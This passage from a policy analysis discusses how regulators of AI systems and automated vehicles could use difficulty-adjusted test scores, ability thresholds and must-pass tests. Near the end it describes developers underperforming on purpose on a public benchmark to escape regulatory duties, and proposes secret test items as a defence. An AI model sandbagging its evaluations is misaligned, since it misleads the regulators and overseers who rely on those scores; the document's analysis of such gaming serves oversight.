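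The regulator's control over the items seems to matter most. The nursing council can test a question on thousands of candidates before it counts, and can drop it if it produces odd results. FMCSA has to use whatever inspectors find, and a carrier's record depends on where it drives and why police stopped its vehicles. A model can adjust for some of this, but only if the agency knows how the data were produced.

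How easily a result can be explained depends less on the mathematics than FMCSA implied in its objections. Nurses cannot calculate their own exam scores, but the difficulty of each question is set before the question counts, and other candidates' answers that day cannot change who passes. Hospitals, by contrast, could lose stars because the weights had changed, and trucking companies would have faced the same risk under the monthly re-estimation that the panel wanted. Fixed, published weights would have answered much of the complaint that results were hard to explain, but it would have been no easier to justify giving less weight to driving 15 mph over the limit than to driving 6 mph over.

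## Could regulators of AI and automated driving require it?

None of the main laws on AI or automated driving specifies a method for combining test results, but most are worded loosely enough to allow a difficulty-adjusted score, so regulators could often ask for one without new legislation. Requiring disclosure of every item's result is easy to defend, but a legal threshold on estimated ability would need much better evidence than exists now.

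### What the current rules require

| Rule | What it requires | Where a scoring method could be added |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable systems | Evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools | Detailed rules or guidance from the European Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Technical standards |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities | Updates to the code, or guidance |
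| California's SB 53 | Published risk thresholds and summaries of assessments | The developer's own published framework |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case supported by credible tests | The guidance on interpreting the regulation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles | Scenario tests and a justified limit on remaining risk | The manufacturer's evidence, or an amendment |
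| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Proof that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The government's statement of safety principles |
| US federal policy on automated vehicles | Self-certification and crash reports | A new federal rule or order |

A company could use an item response model in its evidence under any of these rules, but no regulator would have to accept the result.

#### AI

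The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable systems that can do many kinds of task. A system belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the text of Article 51 on Prighter, the evaluation of these capabilities must rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Either an item response model or a plain average would fit that wording.

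For now, the Act mostly relies on computing power. It presumes that a system has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still contains this power. The Commission could probably use it to add an ability score, though perhaps not to abandon the computing threshold.

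The European Commission can also test systems itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a system's trained parameters, or weights, and to the computers that run it. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's queries, which would help keep test items secret. The regulation covers the choice of independent experts and the handling of confidential documents in detail, but doesn't specify how to score the results.

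Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its Safety and Security chapter requires them to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. They must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may help an official understand a test, but they are far too few to calibrate its items.

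In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Each company may have several systems, but related systems provide less independent evidence about an item. The AI Office would therefore have to calibrate its items partly on systems outside this group, such as smaller open-weight ones.

The Act has separate requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Developers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, and must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting standards with the details. A standard could specify an item response model, but an error rate for the intended use will usually help a buyer more than an ability estimate in logits.

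California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers of the most advanced systems must publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments when they release a new system, but they can choose the statistical method.

#### Automated driving

In June 2026, the UN body that sets vehicle standards adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. At a meeting in March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted it said the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. A parallel UN regulation for countries with other approval systems,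 including the United States, does not prescribe a single performance metric, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A manufacturer could use difficulty estimates in its safety case, for example to show that its simulated scenarios were at least as hard as a competitor's. It would have to defend those estimates, because the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. Regulators have also been drafting guidance on what evidence to accept, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Statistical advice would fit better in that guidance than in the regulation itself, because the guidance should be easier to revise.

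EU Regulation 2022/1426 comes closest to setting a numerical safety target. It gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for new automated vehicles. An ability estimate cannot show whether a vehicle meets this limit, because it does not account for how often dangerous situations occur.

The UK Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An item response model could help make this comparison by including human drivers among the test-takers, but it would still have to be combined with data on exposure and harm.

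In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of certain crashes involving automated driving. Neither process produces a table of how different systems perform on the same scenarios. California publishes reports of how often automated test vehicles disengage, including the circumstances and the miles driven, but Kang notes that these are not equivalent to testing every system on the same scenarios.

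### Proposals to classify AI by measured ability

In 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published a collection of studies by outside experts. Two of the studies propose ways to classify AI systems by measured ability. The studies do not represent the Commission's position, but the Joint Research Centre (2025) expected them to inform its work under the Act.

#### Ability on a scale of task demands

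In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ask when a system is general enough to fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. They reject averaging accuracy across benchmarks, partly because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how easy it is to guess the answers.

They recommend an existing set of over 16,000 questions called ADeLe. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each question demands in areas such as attention, comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning. A system's ability in one area is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To measure ability at a given level, the analyst leaves out questions that demand more than that level in any other area, so that weakness in another area doesn't lower the score.

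This is close to item response theory, but item difficulties come from rubrics instead of other systems' results, so a regulator could score a new system without calibrating thousands of items on its competitors. However, the rubrics may be wrong about what is difficult for AI.

Burden and colleagues would like the levels to reflect how many people could answer the questions, with about one person in 1,000 able to answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Checking a level 5 question directly would require testing roughly 100,000 people. They suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating with an item response curve, but this has the same weakness as using such a curve to predict rare driving failures.

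They leave the authorities to choose the cut-off, but their results show how much that choice matters. The table shows how many of their 15 systems would qualify, based on the plain average of each system's abilities.

| Cut-off | Systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

Burden and colleagues think that a cut-off of 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which systems are general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. However, their table gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90, just below the cut-off, while a much smaller DeepSeek system with 14 billion parameters would qualify with 4.13. A regulator would struggle to defend a legal line that GPT-4o fails and the smaller system passes, although neither result proves that the scale is wrong.

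The type of average hardly mattered, because most of the systems had fairly balanced abilities. The number of areas in which a system had to reach the cut-off mattered more. Burden and colleagues suggest that requiring three out of four areas might be reasonable, since even the best systems have occasional blind spots.

#### A weighted score and a reference system

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a way to classify the most capable systems. They run a principal component analysis on the benchmark results of more than 30 systems and use the first component as the score, rather than fitting an item response model. In their example, each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The score is 2.60 times the MMLU-Pro result, plus 3.27 times the GPQA-Diamond result, plus 2.30 times the result on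 MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics), plus 1.98 times the result on HumanEval (simple programming), minus 5.25. The cut-off is the score of a reference system that the authority chooses. They use GPT-4o as an illustration, which gives a cut-off of 0.99.

Suppose a system scores 70%, 50%, 55% and 85% on the four benchmarks. Its total is 1.15, so it counts as highly capable. If it scored 44% instead of 50% on GPQA-Diamond, its total would be 0.96 and the system would no longer count as highly capable. That benchmark has 198 questions, so a developer could change the system's legal status by making it fail 12 more of them.

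When Hobbhahn and colleagues rescaled the four benchmarks to run from 0 to 1, the method gave each benchmark almost the same weight. They recommend a plain average of the rescaled results if the authority wants a score that a large audience can understand. Every system takes the same benchmarks under this proposal, so a plain average does nearly as well as a more elaborate score.

Difficulty adjustment becomes more useful when the benchmarks change. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the authority to review the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months and to drop tests that the best systems have nearly mastered. Their example is already dated, since leading systems now score over 90% on GPQA-Diamond. Scores from different sets of benchmarks can't be compared directly, but an item response model could put them on a common scale if the sets shared items or if some systems took both.

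#### High capability is not the same as high risk

In the same collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues against relying on capability alone to decide which systems need extra scrutiny, because a system with middling general scores might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren proposes two triggers, one based on capability and the other on tests of specific harms. To save money, only systems that are fairly capable or meant for high-risk settings would take the most expensive safety tests.

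### What advocates of the method recommend

Kang suggests that NHTSA and the bodies that check compliance with the AI Act consider reporting difficulty-adjusted scores beside simple averages, though Kang's evidence comes from simulations. Kang also suggests that regulators can use estimates of discrimination to decide which driving conditions to make compulsory in tests. In the simulation, driving in a dense city at night separated the systems best. But regulators also have to test conditions in which nearly every system succeeds if a rare failure there could kill someone.

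Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that leading laboratories and evaluators adopt item response theory for safety tests, but they do not call for a law requiring it. They want evaluators to check whether each new benchmark measures anything that existing ones miss, and they suggest that short tests would let small laboratories and independent auditors evaluate more systems. The cost of testing also matters to regulators. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work by the AI Office and the JRC on how evaluations can be informative about risk without being too burdensome.

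Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also think that no one should use their scores, or any benchmark score, to support a consequential claim about safety without evidence that the score agrees with other measures of the same thing and predicts real outcomes. They think safety evaluation has barely begun to collect such evidence. This is a strong reason for regulators to start with requirements that produce data.

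### Four forms a requirement could take

The table outlines how each form might work. No regulator has adopted these arrangements for AI or automated driving.

| | Disclose item results | Report both scores | Name a method | Set an ability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the items? | Whoever owns the test | Whoever owns the test | The regulator or a contractor | The regulator, in secret |
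| Who holds the calibration? | Nobody needs one | One shared institute | The regulator, which publishes it | The regulator, which fixes it for a set period |
| Is there a cut-off? | No | No | Only if another rule sets one | Yes |
| What if items leak? | Mark them in the data | Publish scores with and without them | Drop them under a written rule | Replace them and test again |
| What if the scale changes? | Anyone can reanalyse the data | Publish old and new scores together | Give each version a number | Keep earlier decisions until a new test |
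| Where do must-pass tests go? | Mark the failures in the table | List failures beside the scores | Keep them out of the formula | Make them a separate condition |

#### Disclosing the result of every item

A regulator could require companies to submit a table with a code for each item and the result of each attempt. To be useful, the table would also need the date, the version of the system, any tools it used and the grading method.

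The best argument for this form is that it doesn't commit anyone to a disputed statistical method. A regulator with the full table can calculate a pass rate, fit a 1PL model, or look for the one failure that matters most. Outside researchers can check the work if they have access. It should also cost companies little, because a company that has run a test already has the results.

Disclosure's main weakness is that it does not link different companies' tests. If two manufacturers each use only their own driving scenarios, the regulator would have to add some shared ones to both tests. It would also have to stop companies from submitting only their best runs, perhaps by making them register each test before running it.

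Full publication would be unwise for some safety tests. A public list of which systems answer which dangerous requests would help people choose a system to misuse, even if it described the requests only briefly. The regulator and approved researchers could see the full table, while the public saw only totals. Replacing the questions with codes may not hide them if the benchmark is public, since someone could run a well-known system on it and match the passes and failures to those in the table.

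This form has no cut-off for companies to appeal, but they could still dispute a result or the release of confidential data. A must-pass test is easy to add, because a failure remains visible instead of being hidden by an average.

#### Reporting both scores

Kang suggests that a company or regulator publish both the ordinary pass rate and a difficulty-adjusted score. A large gap between the two would be a sign that the system had attempted unusually easy or hard items. Keeping the pass rate would also give people a number they could check with simple arithmetic.

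One institute would have to calibrate the items for everyone, as CAISI does for its own evaluations, so all the adjusted scores would be on the same scale. The institute could publish each item's difficulty without the question itself, so a company could recalculate its score from its own results.

The strongest objection to requiring item response theory is that a regulator often has a better option, which is to order every company to take the same test. An organisation that compiles a public leaderboard can't do this and has to accept whatever results exist. When every system takes the same test, the pass rate and the 1PL score rank the systems in the same order, so the 1PL score adds little.

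A common test is not always possible, though. One automated vehicle may be approved only for motorways and another only for city streets, and an AI system from 2028 may take different tests from one released in 2026. Both scores would be most useful in these cases, if the tests share enough items or enough systems have taken both tests. A regulator could require the second score only when companies' systems have taken different items.

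Having two scores also lets companies choose which one to advertise. Publishing the scores together, with their margins of error and a list of any must-pass failures, would make it harder to advertise only one. If some test items leaked, the institute could publish the score with and without them so that readers could see how much it depended on those items.

#### Naming a statistical method

A law or standard could go further and specify the calculation, for example a 1PL model with published difficulties. The main benefit is that nobody could choose a method after seeing which one gave the best result. Analysts can otherwise let discrimination vary, change the priors or replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones, and each decision can change how a system ranks against a close rival.

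Fixed difficulties would also let companies calculate how much a successful appeal would change a score. Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 items, all with a difficulty of 0. Its 1PL ability is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If the regulator agrees to remove five of the passed items because they leaked, the system has passed 55 of 95 and its ability falls to ln(55/40), or 0.32. The company can do this calculation itself, which would have answered one of FMCSA's complaints about the model for trucking companies.

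A company could appeal by arguing that the regulator had departed from the method or used a faulty item. Someone outside the regulator would need to see the item for the second kind of appeal to be heard fairly. The EU's July 2026 rules on fines offer a partial template. A company has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the documents under confidentiality terms that prevent them from sharing the documents with the company. However, the right of access doesn't cover the Commission's own confidential information and internal documents, and it isn't clear whether these would include test items and calibration data.

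Finding independent people to do the calibration may be difficult too. When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a system, it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. Evaluation organisations often work with the leading laboratories, so this requirement could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

The case against naming a method is that the field is changing too quickly. Epoch AI has already replaced the statistical method behind its index, and the evidence does not support the idea that safety tests measure a single ability. If a law named the 1PL, evaluators might have to keep using it after discovering that it did not fit the data. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own proposal and recommend that any policy based on it allow a switch to better techniques.

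A regulator could instead specify what evaluators must demonstrate about their method. For example, they might have to predict results left out of the calibration and show that removing one family of systems does not change the ranking much. The UN driving rules similarly require manufacturers to prove that their simulations are credible. If regulators do name a method, it would be safer to do so in guidance or a versioned technical standard than in primary legislation.

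#### Setting a legal threshold on ability

The most ambitious requirement would attach legal duties to a system's estimated ability. For AI, the best argument for this is that computing power is a poor measure of capability. Better data and algorithms can produce a more capable system from the same amount of computation, so a fixed computing threshold may miss some capable systems and include some weak ones. An ability threshold would be based on something closer to what the Act is about.

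Before training starts, developers know roughly how much computing power they will use, but they can measure ability only once there is a system to test. An ability threshold would therefore work better as an addition to the computing threshold than as a replacement, at least for duties that begin during training.

A statistical model cannot determine the cut-off, meaning how able a system must be before it needs extra oversight. A panel could describe a system that only just warrants concern and estimate its chance of passing each item, as nurses do for the NCLEX, the nursing licensing exam. But nurses have met many newly qualified colleagues, while nobody has comparable experience of AI systems just capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

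A regulator could choose a reference system instead, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. The law would then apply to any system at least as capable as the reference, and refitting the scale would matter less because both systems' scores would move together. The regulator would need lasting access to the reference system to run it on new items. Because companies often withdraw old systems, the regulator might have to keep a copy or choose a system with open weights.

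A further difficulty is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems, so the cut-off has to rise as the best systems improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some systems would no longer qualify as a result. But a system that could help with a cyberattack in January is just as capable in July, even if newer systems have overtaken it. A regulator concerned with absolute danger would need a fixed threshold for the relevant skill, which does not fit well with the Act's wording.

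**Deciding close cases.** Suppose the cut-off is 2.0 logits and a system's standard error is 0.2. A regulator that has to show with 95% confidence that the system is above the cut-off needs an estimate of at least 2.33, while a developer that has to show with the same confidence that it is below needs an estimate of no more than 1.67. Between those figures, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The law would have to assign that burden, and could require a longer test for systems in the gap. Four times as many equally informative items would halve the gap.

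Under the current Act, a developer whose system meets the criteria can argue that it is an exception and does not present systemic risks. If the Commission designates a system on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Developers can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. The same routes could apply to an ability threshold, but judges would have to review disputes about test items, calibration and margins of error.

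Unlike most exam candidates, a developer may want a low score, because a high one can bring extra duties. Leaked items would raise a system's score and could bring it under the rules by mistake, so the developer would have a reason to report the leak. Deliberate underperformance is the bigger risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage it, since customers look at the same benchmarks. They also propose hidden test sets, and say that if the regulator gets much better performance using the developer's stated methods, the regulator's result should take precedence.

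Part of their proposal could make cheating easier. To save money, a system that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not have to take the other tests, so a developer could avoid them by underperforming on one public benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can test their own systems, but secret items are harder to train on or to fail deliberately. A sensible compromise would be to use public items for a first estimate and secret ones for any system near the cut-off. The regulator could run the secret items on its own computers if it obtained the system's weights.

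A manufacturer wants its automated vehicle to do well in testing, so a leaked scenario could make an unsafe vehicle look safe. The authority would then have to test again with new scenarios. Even without leaks, an ability threshold is a poor basis for approving vehicles, because a limit on the rate of serious harm addresses safety directly.

**Must-pass tests.** A low score on general ability must not exempt a system from scrutiny. Under Vanschoren's two triggers, a system below the capability cut-off could still need scrutiny if it did badly on a test of a specific harm. Regulators could likewise refuse approval to any vehicle that fails a basic scenario, whatever its overall score. These tests need their own rules for repeat attempts and appeals. A vehicle that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt, and a 96% chance of passing within two attempts if the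 company can retake the test.
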